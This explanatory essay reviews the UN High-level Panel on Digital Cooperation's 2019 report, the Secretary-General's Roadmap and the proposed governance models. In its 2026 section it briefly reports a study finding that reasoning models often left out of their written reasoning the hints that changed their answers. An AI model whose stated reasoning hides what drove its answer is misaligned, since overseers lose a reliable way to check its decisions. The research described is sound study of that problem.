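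Voluntary enrolment is the hardest of these to keep. Much of the economic gain depends on nearly everyone using the system, and a bank saves money if it can stop checking paper documents. After a few years the alternatives may exist in law but involve a long queue in a distant office. The Panel did not say who should pay for these alternatives, or who would monitor the system if the government was misusing it. Its members agreed only that digital ID had immense potential, was open to abuse, and needed principles to govern its use. None of the formal recommendations mentions digital ID.

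### Help desks

Recommendation 2 proposed regional "digital help desks", which organisations such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could lead with the UN's regional commissions. The Panel worried that officials were making expensive decisions about things they did not understand. It had heard in its consultations that many regulators and legislators knew too little to write good rules, deal with technology companies or explain the issues to the public. Help desk staff would do research, train officials and answer requests for advice from governments, small firms and civil society. A global desk would coordinate the regional ones.

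A help desk would also be the simple entry point that the Panel had found missing. Digital Watch compared its own database of digital policy mechanisms to one function of such a desk, so part of the service arguably existed already. To help a ministry draft a data protection law, however, the desks would have needed permanent expert staff, and the Panel did not discuss how many or how to fund them.

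The desks' advice could also have been biased, because they were to recommend "open-source or licensed products and platforms" while coordinating closely with the private sector. A small country with no experts of its own would have struggled to tell neutral advice from a sales pitch, and the Panel proposed no rule against conflicts of interest.

### Human rights law and social media companies

The Panel held that human rights apply online exactly as they do offline. But governments had drafted the main treaties before the internet existed, and it was "far from obvious" how to apply them to, say, an algorithm that spreads a lie. In Recommendation 3A the Panel therefore urged the Secretary-General to start a review, across all UN agencies, of how existing human rights agreements applied to new technologies, but it did not ask for new treaties. Anyone could submit views to the review.

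The report cited 188 government-ordered internet shutdowns in 2018, up from 108 the year before. It accepted that a government might want to cut off social media after a terrorist attack to stop dangerous rumours, but noted that shutdowns could also be part of a sustained policy of denying people information. Some courts had already begun to interpret how rights apply online. India's Supreme Court, for example, had defined what the right to privacy meant in a digital setting.

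The Information Society Department of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, welcomed the Panel's attention to human rights and human agency. However, the Panel took no clear side on the most contested privacy question, whether governments should be able to make companies bypass the security of their own products. It described Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone, and said some governments were forcing companies to build in "backdoors". It then said that surveillance should not violate international human rights law, a position both sides in the Apple dispute could have accepted.

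Recommendation 3B addressed social media companies. The Panel argued that they had "often reacted slowly and inadequately" when people misused their services, citing the live-streamed mass shootings in New Zealand and incitement against an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It relied on the UN's non-binding *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* of 2011, under which states have a duty to protect human rights, and companies have a responsibility to respect them and to assess their own effects on those rights.

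In its formal recommendation, the Panel asked companies only to "fully understand and respond to" concerns, with outside help. In the body of the report, it also wanted them to have staff and procedures that could prevent violations or quickly put them right. One interviewee had told the Panel that companies struggled to understand local conditions fast enough in a developing conflict and might welcome outside advice, perhaps from the UN. This difficulty may explain part of the failure in places like Myanmar, but it does not explain why a company would enter a market without staff who knew the place. The Panel proposed no penalty for companies that did so.

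The Panel was firmer about children, who made up a third of internet users. It wanted strict standards for designing services that children use and for obtaining consent to collect their data, and cited American rules and a British draft code as examples. Recommendation 3C, on artificial intelligence, belongs with the Panel's other work on that subject.

### A commitment on trust and security

In Recommendation 4, the Panel proposed a "Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security", separate from the general commitment on digital cooperation that it also suggested. As examples of the threat, it cited hackers who stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 by manipulating the SWIFT payments network, and the NotPetya malware, which cost the shipping firm Maersk an estimated $250 million in 2017. It also noted that nearly 60 states were pursuing offensive cyber capabilities, and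 that once a cyber weapon is released, others can turn it against its maker.

Some rules for how states behave in cyberspace already existed. The General Assembly had set up a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, which decide by consensus. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace, and the 2015 group added eleven voluntary norms. In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres later cited the norm that states should not carry out or knowingly support digital activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure.

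The Panel thought the norms were not being implemented. The origin of a cyber-attack is often hard to prove, and companies can help trace it, but the UN talks were mainly between governments. A commitment open to companies and civil society could help countries apply the norms, strengthen their defences and push software makers towards stricter practices. The Panel compared this to the Cold War, when rivals slowly built a little trust by cooperating on a few shared interests, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

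France had launched a similar agreement, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, in November 2018. By the time of the report, 65 countries and 334 companies had joined, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India had not. The Panel noted these absences but did not explain why the same governments would join its own proposed commitment. It also wrote that trust needed "mechanisms to impose costs for violations", but Recommendation 4 included none. Without the major cyber powers or penalties for violations, the commitment would mostly have bound those least likely to cause the problem.

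### How precise were the recommendations?

The terms of reference required "actionable recommendations". One way to test these eight is to check whether each specifies who should act, a deadline and a measure of success. The table includes details from the commentary as well as the formal wording.

| Recommendation | Who should act | Deadline | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: access | Nobody named | 2030 | Every adult, but "affordable" is undefined |
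| 1B: digital public goods | An alliance "involving the UN" | None | None, beyond the platform existing |
| 1C: women and marginalised groups | Almost everyone; the World Bank and UN for research | None | None |
| 1D: metrics | UN, IMF, World Bank, other development banks, OECD | "Urgently" | Figures in annual reports, once someone agrees the metrics |
| 2: help desks | Regional bodies, as a suggestion | None | None, beyond the desks existing |
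| 3A: human rights review | UN Secretary-General | None | None, beyond the review taking place |
| 3B: social media | Social media companies | None | None |
| 4: trust and security | Nobody named | None | None |

None of the recommendations passes all three tests. The access target has a date and a number, but no government or company is responsible for meeting it. The human rights review has no date, but Guterres could start it on his own authority.

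Some vagueness was reasonable, because the Panel argued that the right policies depended on local conditions, and a detailed programme for every country would have been presumptuous. But the Panel could easily have named actors and deadlines. It could have asked the Secretary-General to complete the human rights review within two years, or the World Bank to publish a first set of inclusion metrics by 2021, without intruding on any country's sovereignty.

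### Tax, competition and data flows

On several economic questions, the members only described the options. They called tax, trade, consumer protection and competition the "guard rails" of the digital economy and said international cooperation on them was generally not working well.

Tax caused public anger because a technology company could serve millions of people in a country without having a legal entity or paying tax there. The OECD and the G20 were negotiating over how to divide a global company's tax payments between countries, while Italy, France and the United Kingdom had announced their own taxes on digital sales. The Panel worried that differing national rules would hinder trade and might hurt small firms, but it did not say how countries should share the revenue or whether the national taxes were justified.

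On competition, the report explained that digital services tend towards a few large firms because each new user makes a platform more attractive to the next. It set out three approaches. Governments could regulate lightly, which protects innovation but had allowed market power and privacy abuses to grow. They could intervene actively, which helps or harms depending on the regulator's skill. Or they could treat platforms as public utilities like railways, though a digital network is harder to split into parts than a physical one. The Panel did not choose among these approaches, even though its members included Tirole, an expert on the question whose article is cited in the notes as the source for this discussion.

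People were similarly divided over the flow of data across borders. Some argued that restrictions were trade barriers that governments should minimise. Countries that required companies to store data within their borders replied that this encouraged local investment and made global corporations easier to tax. Critics suspected these countries of protectionism or of wanting access to the data. The Panel observed that trade rules are based on the assumption that products are consumed, while people can use the same data repeatedly and it becomes more valuable when combined with other data, but it proposed no rule based on this. In January 2019, 76 members of the World Trade Organization had announced talks on e-commerce, and the Panel said only that any agreement must address the concerns of poorer countries.

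The Panel included members from Alibaba, Google and eBay as well as ministers whose governments wanted to tax or regulate such companies, so it probably could not have agreed on these points in nine months. It instead recommended a process in which regulators would work with companies and citizens and try out new rules on a small scale first. The Panel also made no separate recommendation on employment, a theme listed in its terms of reference, although it discussed retraining and the rights of gig workers at some length.

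## What did the Panel and the Roadmap say about artificial intelligence?

Only one of the eleven recommendations by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, 3C, is about artificial intelligence. It appears among the proposals on human rights and covers "autonomous intelligent systems", roughly, software or machines that reach decisions without a person approving each one. The Panel wanted engineers to design these systems so that people could explain their decisions and be accountable for using them. It said that audits and certification schemes should check the systems against engineering and ethical standards, and that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine. It also called for more cooperation on how to apply such standards "in different social settings", but named no one to organise it.

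### Explanation and appeal

The Panel observed that people were increasingly leaving everyday decisions to software. This saved them time, but the software could also manipulate them, for example by holding their attention on a screen. It could also discriminate, because it reflected its makers' prejudices or was trained on data that left some groups out. The Panel thought this discrimination was often too subtle to notice, even when it affected who got a home loan or health care. An applicant who cannot find out why a bank's software rejected her cannot show that the reason was unlawful, and the bank may not know about the problem.

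Some automated decisions are harder to explain than others. If a bank's software adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, the formula explains the decision. A neural network may combine thousands of inputs through millions of learned numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. Engineers can estimate which inputs mattered by changing them one at a time and watching the result, but the estimate can be wrong.

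Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand, instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. The Panel's wording is closer to her view, since it made explanation a matter of design. But the Panel did not say whether a hospital should give up a more accurate model because no one can explain it, which a regulator applying Recommendation 3C would have to decide.

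The Panel wanted "extreme caution" where software affected people's rights or their social and economic opportunities, and it wanted those people to have a meaningful chance to appeal. In practice, an appeal requires a person who can see the reasons for a decision and has the authority to overturn it.

### Who answers for a machine's decision

Legal systems assume that decisions can be traced back to a person. The Panel worried that people could escape responsibility for what their technology did, and it named three groups who might be liable: the system's developers, those who chose its training data, and those who decided to use it in a given situation.

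A program that looks for skin cancer might miss it in dark-skinned patients. The developer may have written sound code, but whoever chose the training images may have included few of dark skin, and the hospital may have used the program on groups of patients it had never been tested on. Each can blame the other two, and the patient has to work out who made the mistake, usually without access to the code or the data.

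The Panel accepted that liability might fall on one group or on several, but it proposed no rule for dividing liability and no way to make the patient's case easier to prove. A legislature could, for instance, make the hospital pay first and let it recover the money from the developer. The Panel correctly called this area of law complex and fast-changing, but its demand that humans be accountable is much weaker because it did not specify which humans.

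### Audits and certification

An audit needs a standard to check against, an auditor with access to the system, and a consequence for failing. Of these, the Panel addressed only the standards, which it wanted governments and other stakeholders to develop together. It mentioned work on the ethics of autonomous systems by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards.

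Engineering standards are easier to audit than ethical ones. An auditor can measure how often a program makes mistakes, but "non-bias", one of the principles the Panel named, has several reasonable definitions. Suppose a program rates borrowers as risky or safe, and one group defaults more often than another. One definition requires that borrowers labelled risky default at the same rate in both groups. Another requires that the program wrongly label the same share of reliable borrowers as risky in each group. Statisticians had shown by 2017 that a program generally cannot satisfy both definitions when the groups' default rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. An auditor cannot choose between the definitions on technical grounds, so somebody has to make a political choice first. The Panel's call for cooperation on how principles apply in different settings probably reflects this difficulty,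 though the members did not say so.

### Life-and-death decisions

The Panel thought that questions of responsibility were most acute for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets by themselves. It backed Guterres, who wanted states to ban machines that can decide to kill people with no human involvement. Gill, one of the Panel's two executive directors, had chaired the UN talks among government experts on these weapons in 2017 and 2018.

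This is the plainest sentence in 3C and its only prohibition. It is also broader than the ban, because the Panel did not limit it to weapons. Read literally, it would cover a self-driving car that has to brake or swerve, or software that ranks patients for intensive care, though the Panel presumably did not mean to rule out automatic braking. Even for weapons, what it prohibits depends largely on what counts as human involvement. An officer who approves each target is clearly involved, but governments disagree about whether it is enough for an officer to make one decision about many deaths by launching a drone with instructions to attack any tank it finds in an area.

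### The Panel's other remarks on AI

Outside 3C, the Panel mentioned AI mostly in passing, including when discussing cyberattacks. It warned that "deepfakes", realistic fake audio and video of real people, would make it harder to tell truth from misinformation. Algorithms might help find and remove false content, but the Panel asked whether anyone could trust them to be accurate and impartial.

The Panel saw little value in predicting whether robots and AI would create more jobs than they destroyed, though it noted that technology had historically created more. This was sensible, since the forecasts contradicted one another.

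The Panel wrote that academics had traditionally cooperated on AI across borders, but that governments had a reason to keep their work secret, because a future breakthrough could shift the balance of power. It did not connect this secrecy to the call for audits, although a government that hides a system from its rivals will not want an international auditor to inspect it.

### What was new in 2019

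Two non-binding sets of AI principles came out just before the Panel reported in June 2019. An expert group appointed by the European Commission issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April, and 42 governments adopted the OECD's AI Principles in May.

| Subject | Panel | OECD | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Engineers should design for it | People should be able to understand outcomes, as far as the context and the state of the art allow | A suitable explanation on demand when a system significantly affects someone's life |
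| Challenging a decision | A meaningful chance to appeal | People whom a system harms can challenge the outcome | Accessible ways to get redress |
| Accountability | Humans, for the system's use | Those who develop or run the system, according to their roles | Mechanisms for responsibility before and after deployment |
| Checks | Audits and certification | Records that allow tracing, and risk management | Independent audits where fundamental rights or safety are at stake; certification as an option |
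| Weapons | Support for a ban | Not covered | A critical concern; support for the European Parliament's call for a ban |
| Safety | High ethical and engineering standards, without detail | A separate principle covering a system's whole life | A separate requirement, including fallback plans |

Very little in 3C was new. The Panel itself described explainable decisions and human accountability as an emerging global consensus. The right to appeal was older, because EU data protection law had let people contest some fully automated decisions since May 2018. The European experts went into much more detail than the Panel about what an audit or an explanation should involve.

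The clause on weapons was the clearest difference from the OECD text, and it was notable because the Panel included executives from American and Chinese technology companies. The Panel was also more demanding than the OECD on audits. It had a wider audience too, because it was advising the UN Secretary-General and nearly every state belongs to the UN. The OECD's 42 governments included only a handful of developing countries, and the Commission's experts were writing for Europe. If 3C mattered, it was mainly because it brought principles from smaller groups into the UN.

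### The silence on loss of control

The Panel did not discuss whether people might lose control of a very capable AI system, or whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. That was normal in 2019, when most officials working on AI were concerned with bias, privacy, jobs and weapons, and the systems they knew did narrow tasks such as sorting images or recommending videos. The OECD's principles did not mention these risks either. The EU's experts discussed long-term concerns only briefly, and noted that many people thought superintelligence unrealistic.

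But others had already raised the idea. In 2017, a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. The Global Challenges Foundation, one of the Panel's donors, had listed AI among global catastrophic risks. So the Panel's silence probably reflects what its members thought was urgent, or what 20 people from such different backgrounds could agree on, more than ignorance.

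It had a practical effect on 3C. Appeals and liability both work after something has gone wrong, and they assume that someone can still correct the system or compensate the victim. This is reasonable for a refused loan, but it offers little protection against irreversible harm. To prevent such harm, a government would want to test a system before release and have the power to stop it. Audits could have provided that test, but the Panel did not say when they should happen or who could act on a bad result.

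### The follow-up group

After June 2019, UN staff set up round-table groups of experts, each led by "champions", to follow up on the recommendations. The Future of Life Institute (2024) calls itself the civil society champion for AI under the Roadmap. Accounts of the AI group usually name the governments of France and Finland as the other champions, though Guterres did not list any group's champions in the Roadmap.

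The Future of Life Institute was an interesting choice because it aims to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", which the Panel had left out. That concern is not visible in the Roadmap. The Institute continued to work with the UN on AI, and later gathered 41 people from 25 organisations to draft suggestions for the Global Digital Compact. The headings of these suggestions included transparency and explainability, accountability and fairness, which are close to the themes of 3C.

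### What the Roadmap added

Guterres gave AI five paragraphs of analysis and two of action in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020). He wrote that the Panel's recommendation on AI had drawn "hundreds of responses". Elsewhere he wrote that his staff had contacted the member states and over 300 organisations about the whole report and received "more than 100" replies. He was presumably counting individual comments in the first figure and organisations in the second.

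The Secretary-General endorsed the Panel's sentence on life-and-death decisions, which matched his own call for a ban. He also warned that deepfakes had already influenced public opinion. In a passage on surveillance, he described facial recognition software that misidentified people from some minority groups, and warned that biased systems could deny people loans. Recommendation 3C's wording on explanation, accountability and audits appears only in a footnote, and he announced no step towards an audit scheme.

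Instead, Guterres described three gaps in how the world was dealing with AI:

- Representation: developing countries were absent or poorly represented in most of the prominent forums. He cited the Global Partnership on AI, which a coalition of "mainly like-minded" states led, and the OECD's AI policy observatory. He held up the work on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, as an example of how the UN could include everyone.
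- Coordination: there were over 160 sets of AI principles worldwide and no common platform to bring them together.
- Capacity: governments lacked the expertise to oversee AI or to use it for the SDGs. The ITU's annual "AI for Good" summit was meant to help, but he thought that without a broader effort governments were missing opportunities.

These are mostly the Panel's general complaints about digital cooperation, applied to AI. They concern who takes part in the discussion, while Recommendation 3C was about what AI systems should be like. Joining every forum on Guterres's list would not necessarily help a country find out why a bank's software had refused one of its citizens a loan.

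To address the gaps he had identified, the Secretary-General said he intended to set up a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. It would advise him and "the international community" on AI that was trustworthy, safe, sustainable, based on human rights and good for peace. It could also share good practice and let members exchange views on standards and compliance, while respecting "existing mandates and institutions". This condition echoed the Panel's terms of reference and meant the body would not become a regulator.

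In Recommendation 3C, the Panel had asked only for enhanced cooperation among stakeholders, not for this body, so most of the credit for the idea belongs to Guterres and the people his staff consulted. He gave no date, size or budget for the body, although he promised in the same document to appoint a technology envoy in 2021. The United Nations set it up in October 2023. According to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google-Alphabet.

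The Roadmap also extended the idea of digital public goods to "open artificial intelligence models", provided they respected privacy and the law and did no harm. A developer cannot easily guarantee that an open model will do no harm, because people who download it can change it and use it as they like.

### The four claims in 2026

The decisions of the most advanced systems have become harder to explain, even though many of these systems now write out their reasoning in ordinary language. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is not a reliable record of what produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and, in the cases where a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint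 about 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

Researchers can also trace part of the computation inside a model, but Anthropic's team reported in 2025 that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The leading models do not meet the Panel's standard that developers should design systems whose decisions people can explain.

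Courts have been more practical than Recommendation 3C. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person refused credit by an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. A lender that cannot give such an account has a legal reason to use a simpler model.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal dealt with almost exactly the evasion of accountability that the Panel had feared. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was easy because only one company dealt with the customer. Many businesses now rent a general-purpose model from one firm and adapt it with another's help, so more parties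 could be to blame than the Panel listed. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to help people harmed by AI prove their claims, but dropped them in 2025.

Audits have become law in some places, with mixed results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers in the city found audit reports from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their software. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet the law's requirements before selling them, but in most categories they may do the assessment themselves.

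There is also no agreement on who counts as a qualified auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, but the certificate covers how a company runs its AI work and does not show that a particular model is safe or fair.

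Governments have done the least on the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. They are still discussing these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one state can block agreement. Guterres asked them to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Their expert group's mandate ends that year, and a review conference is due that November.

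## What were the three models for governing digital technology, and what became of them?

After setting out what governments and companies should do, the Panel used the last part of its report to discuss where they should work it out. It had found six gaps in existing cooperation, including low political priority and mistrust between governments, companies and civil society. According to the Panel's *Challenges and gaps*, the people it consulted complained most about results. They wanted more tangible outcomes, better follow-up, and more active participation by governments and companies.

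The Panel's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation* describes three models for closing these gaps. They differ mainly in whether the work happens in one UN forum, in many self-organised groups, or in several tracks led by different organisations.

To compare the three models, suppose a small state is three months from an election, and AI-generated recordings of a candidate admitting to bribery are spreading on two foreign social networks. Neither company has an office in the country. The government asks for international rules on labelling and removing election deepfakes. The Panel did not discuss such a case, but a fake recording of a party leader did circulate in Slovakia two days before its September 2023 election.

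### IGF Plus

The "Internet Governance Forum Plus", or IGF Plus, would have kept the annual UN forum that governments created in 2005 and added new parts. The Panel thought the IGF worth building on because it had established procedures, a UN mandate and 114 national, regional and youth forums linked to it. But its discussions rarely led to action, and too few officials and business people attended, especially from small and developing countries.

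The model had five parts:

- The Advisory Group would prepare the annual meeting and choose a few policy issues to concentrate on each year. The Secretary-General would appoint its members for three years, on the advice of governments and stakeholder groups.
- The Cooperation Accelerator would bring together institutions already working on the same issue and help form coalitions where none existed. Its members would include representatives of commercial technology events such as Web Summit and Mobile World Congress, as well as governments and civil society.
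- The Policy Incubator would respond to requests about possible gaps in regulation. It would first check whether an existing rule covered the problem. If none did, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other decision-makers.
- The Observatory and Help Desk would pass requests for advice to the right organisation, coordinate training and follow trends in digital policy.
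- The IGF Trust Fund would collect voluntary contributions from governments, international organisations and companies.

The secretariat would also have had a link to the Secretary-General's office, because digital issues cut across the UN's departments.

The Policy Incubator was the most important addition. The Panel called it the "currently missing link" between forums that identify gaps in the rules and the bodies that can fill them. It would also have collected feedback from those that adopted its proposals to learn whether the rules worked.

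In the deepfake example, the government would contact the Help Desk, which might find it an expert in election law within days. Meanwhile, the Policy Incubator would look for existing norms, find none that fitted, and invite election officials, journalists, campaigners and the two companies to draft one. They might propose that social networks label AI-generated recordings of candidates and answer complaints from an election authority within 24 hours. The state could write this into its own law, but the companies' home governments could ignore it. The election would almost certainly be over by then, so the benefit would come at the next one.

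### The distributed co-governance model

The Panel modelled the "distributed co-governance architecture", or COGOV, on how engineers run the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, lets volunteers write and publish technical standards that nobody has to adopt. The Panel wanted to extend this approach to economic and social questions.

Most of the work would happen in "digital cooperation networks", temporary groups that anyone with a stake in an issue could form and run. A network would write a norm and a plan for putting it into practice. "Network support platforms" would be permanent hosts that provided facilities, found participants and publicised the results, but could not interfere with a network's membership or conclusions.

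A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate everything else, without making binding decisions. It would organise an annual forum, shared research and a "norm exchange" to connect communities around new norms. A group of volunteers would bring issues to the forum and encourage others to form networks on them.

COGOV's main feature was that it separated designing a norm from enforcing it. A network would propose a rule, and governments or companies would decide whether to use it. If a government turned it into law, the usual regulators and courts would apply it. This would let experts write a norm without waiting for a treaty negotiation, and a state would give up no sovereignty because nothing would apply to it until its own authorities agreed.

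The comparison with engineering is weakest on compliance. Device makers follow internet standards because a device that ignores them cannot communicate with the rest of the network, but a social network that ignores a norm on deepfakes works just as well and may even gain viewers. The Panel mentioned "implementation incentives" but did not say what they would be.

In the example, the small state could form a network with neighbouring election commissions and fact-checkers without anyone's permission, and invite the two companies to join. Similarly, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The companies wrote their own commitments and set no penalties for breaking them. A small state's network might get the same kind of promise if the companies took part, but it would have little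 to bargain with.

### The Digital Commons Architecture

The third proposal, the "Digital Commons Architecture", drew on how countries manage the sea, space and the climate. The Panel cited the principle of "common heritage" in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires states to protect shared resources for future generations. It thought common internet protocols had some of the same characteristics as these resources, and noted that people had begun to discuss data and AI in similar terms.

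Work would be divided into tracks, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. The participants would choose the subjects. The Panel suggested starting with data for the SDGs, AI in agriculture and health, or a global process for certifying the ethics of new technology. Working groups in each track would try things out and report what they learned. A small secretariat inside the UN would coordinate the tracks and run an annual meeting, where participants would review the reports and issue guidance.

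The Panel compared this to the International Competition Network, in which national competition authorities exchange experience and agree on non-binding recommended practices. The network is a closer match than the law of the sea, a binding treaty with an international authority to control deep-seabed mining. The Panel borrowed the idea of shared stewardship from that treaty but did not propose a treaty or an authority.

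UNESCO might lead a track on deepfakes in which several countries holding elections tried different rules. One might require a visible label, and another might require companies to remove fakes during the last week of a campaign. The annual meeting would compare the results and recommend what had worked. This model would produce the best evidence of the three, but would probably be the slowest to help. The choice of lead organisation would also matter, because an industry consortium would probably favour rules that were cheap for its members.

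### Who decides, who pays and who complies

| Question | IGF Plus | COGOV | Digital Commons Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Advisory Group picks the main issues; interested parties draft proposals | Whoever joins a network | Each track's leader and participants; the annual meeting issues guidance |
| Who pays? | Voluntary donors to the trust fund | Mostly unspecified, though governments could support networks | Voluntary donors, and perhaps company membership fees |
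| What does it produce? | Policy proposals, norms and advice | Voluntary norms and plans for adopting them | Guidance, lessons from practice and model standards |
| What could make anyone comply? | A government or other body that adopts the proposal | Incentives, or a law based on the norm | A "soft" review of reports, or binding rules made elsewhere |

None of the three models could compel a company to do anything without a decision by someone outside the model. The small state would still rely mainly on its own parliament for power over the two social networks, which could threaten to leave its market. The European Union can regulate the same companies more easily because they cannot do without its customers.

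The models also addressed some of the six gaps better than others. They dealt well with the shortage of advice for small countries and the lack of contact between institutions. But none gave a head of government much reason to attend, and trust between companies and governments would have had to develop through the meetings themselves.

### Why the Panel chose none, and what critics said

The Panel's members agreed that cooperation had to improve and should avoid both over-regulation and "complete laissez-faire", but "no single vision emerged". Some people in the discussions doubted that the world needed new mechanisms and preferred to strengthen existing agencies. The Panel wrote that the models' common features could be combined once the broad direction was clear. Participants in a discussion covered by Digital Watch's *Internet governance and digital cooperation* agreed that the options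 were not mutually exclusive, although the Swiss official Thomas Schneider strongly supported IGF Plus.

Some readers found the report thin. Nnenna Nwakanma, an internet policy advocate who had taken part in the Panel's consultations in Europe and Africa, wrote in *Because I am involved* that she had expected more depth and was "a bit underwhelmed". The chapter on models gives no budgets or staff numbers and does not explain how a policy group would settle a disagreement. Leaving out budgets may have been reasonable, since the Panel offered the models as starting points for a consultation and governments could have rejected them. That does not justify the missing decision rules, because governments had been arguing since Tunis about who should decide.

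The proposals also risked duplication. The Panel had complained that there were more than a thousand mechanisms, yet it proposed an accelerator, an incubator and a network of networks. It argued that bringing discussions together would reduce the burden by "clarifying who is doing what". This could happen if people stopped attending the older meetings. But the Panel did not propose closing or merging any existing bodies, so the immediate effect would have been to increase the number of mechanisms.

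All three models also relied on voluntary norms. DotAsia, the organisation that runs the .asia internet domain, noticed that the Panel wrote explicitly about multi-stakeholder arrangements while Guterres kept speaking of "inclusive multilateralism". A government that wanted binding rules would find little help in the chapter. Supporters of soft law can reply that non-binding norms are faster to agree and sometimes become law later. The OECD's non-binding privacy guidelines of 1980, for example, influenced privacy laws in many countries. This is a good argument for slow-moving problems, but the privacy laws took years to follow, which is too slow for a government facing deepfakes before an election.

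### The consultation on the models

In Recommendation 5A, the Panel asked the Secretary-General to begin an "agile and open consultation process" on new mechanisms "as a matter of urgency", according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The consultation would start from the three models. In the same recommendation, the Panel suggested a global commitment on digital cooperation for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 and mentioned a possible technology envoy. In Recommendation 5B, it supported a multi-stakeholder approach to regulation that could adapt quickly, but did not assign anyone to carry it out.

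The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, had supported the Panel's work but complained that the Panel's members were not chosen transparently. It hoped that Guterres would keep drawing on contributions from stakeholders.

Germany and the United Arab Emirates led the follow-up with the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, by then the Secretary-General's Special Adviser. They wrote up the results in *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates, 2020). They circulated a draft in July. EuroDIG (2020), the European regional internet governance forum, reports that they presented the paper to Guterres on 3 September.

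The consultation reached people in over 100 countries. It included discussions at the 2019 IGF in Berlin, meetings with African, Arab and Latin American organisations, and a virtual discussion with participants from more than 80 countries. About 30 "key constituents" with expertise in internet governance advised the organisers, who also received more than 30 written contributions. The pandemic forced the organisers to move much of the consultation online.

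In their July draft, the two governments reported that IGF Plus had "by far the most support" as a starting point. Many participants wanted to add COGOV's self-organised networks to it, and some liked the Digital Commons Architecture's emphasis on norms. Participants preferred "an ambitious evolution to a revolution", and none wanted the IGF to negotiate treaties.

Support for IGF Plus was probably real, but the consultation likely exaggerated it. Germany had just hosted the IGF, and many of the people consulted already attended it. According to EuroDIG's *NEWS on the Follow up Process on Digital Cooperation* page, national and regional IGFs ran their own survey for the process, which focused on IGF Plus. People who had given up on the forum, or had never heard of it, had less reason to answer.

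The two governments did not simply endorse the Panel's design. The table compares it with their July draft and with what happened afterwards.

| Part of IGF Plus | July 2020 draft | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Group | Keep it, with clear rules for choosing and rotating members | The existing group continued |
| Cooperation Accelerator | Create it | Nobody did |
| Policy Incubator | Strengthen the IGF's existing working groups instead | The IGF set up small "policy networks", including one on AI |
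| Observatory and Help Desk | Create both, mainly to direct people to existing services | The IGF has neither |
| IGF Trust Fund | Keep it and hire professional fundraisers | The forum continued to depend on donations |
| Link to the Secretary-General's office | Move the secretariat closer to it | The secretariat stayed in the UN's economic and social affairs department |

The IGF's policy networks come closest to the Policy Incubator, since their volunteers write recommendations between annual meetings. But they lack the most useful part of the Panel's idea, which was to take requests from governments about gaps in their rules. A small state that asked the IGF for rules on deepfakes today would get a discussion and perhaps a report.

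### The dispute over a high-level body

In the Roadmap of June 2020, three months before he received the options paper, Guterres proposed a "strategic and empowered multi-stakeholder high-level body" for the IGF. It would deal with urgent issues, follow up on the forum's discussions and pass its recommendations to bodies that could act on them. This proposal, which was not in the Panel's model, attracted more argument than any other reform. In the passage on the three models, which OCCAM's *Global Digital Cooperation* reproduces, Guterres saw "momentum" behind IGF Plus but noted that some people wanted to keep examining the alternatives. Some states were considering a national or regional trial of COGOV, but no significant trial seems to have followed.

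The options paper backed the high-level body. Its draft described a small group, similar to an executive committee, that would include business leaders and academics and work alongside the Advisory Group. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Grasping the opportunities of digital technology* (2020) said such a group could "give the IGF a face".

Digital Watch's *#IGF2020* (2020), a report on the 2020 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), said that the IGF "barely registers in the global public space". No news agency had covered the meeting that week. *The Economist* had just proposed a "grand tech bargain" between countries, but mentioned the forum only briefly. Busy ministers had little reason to attend, and without them the forum's conclusions were less likely to become policy.

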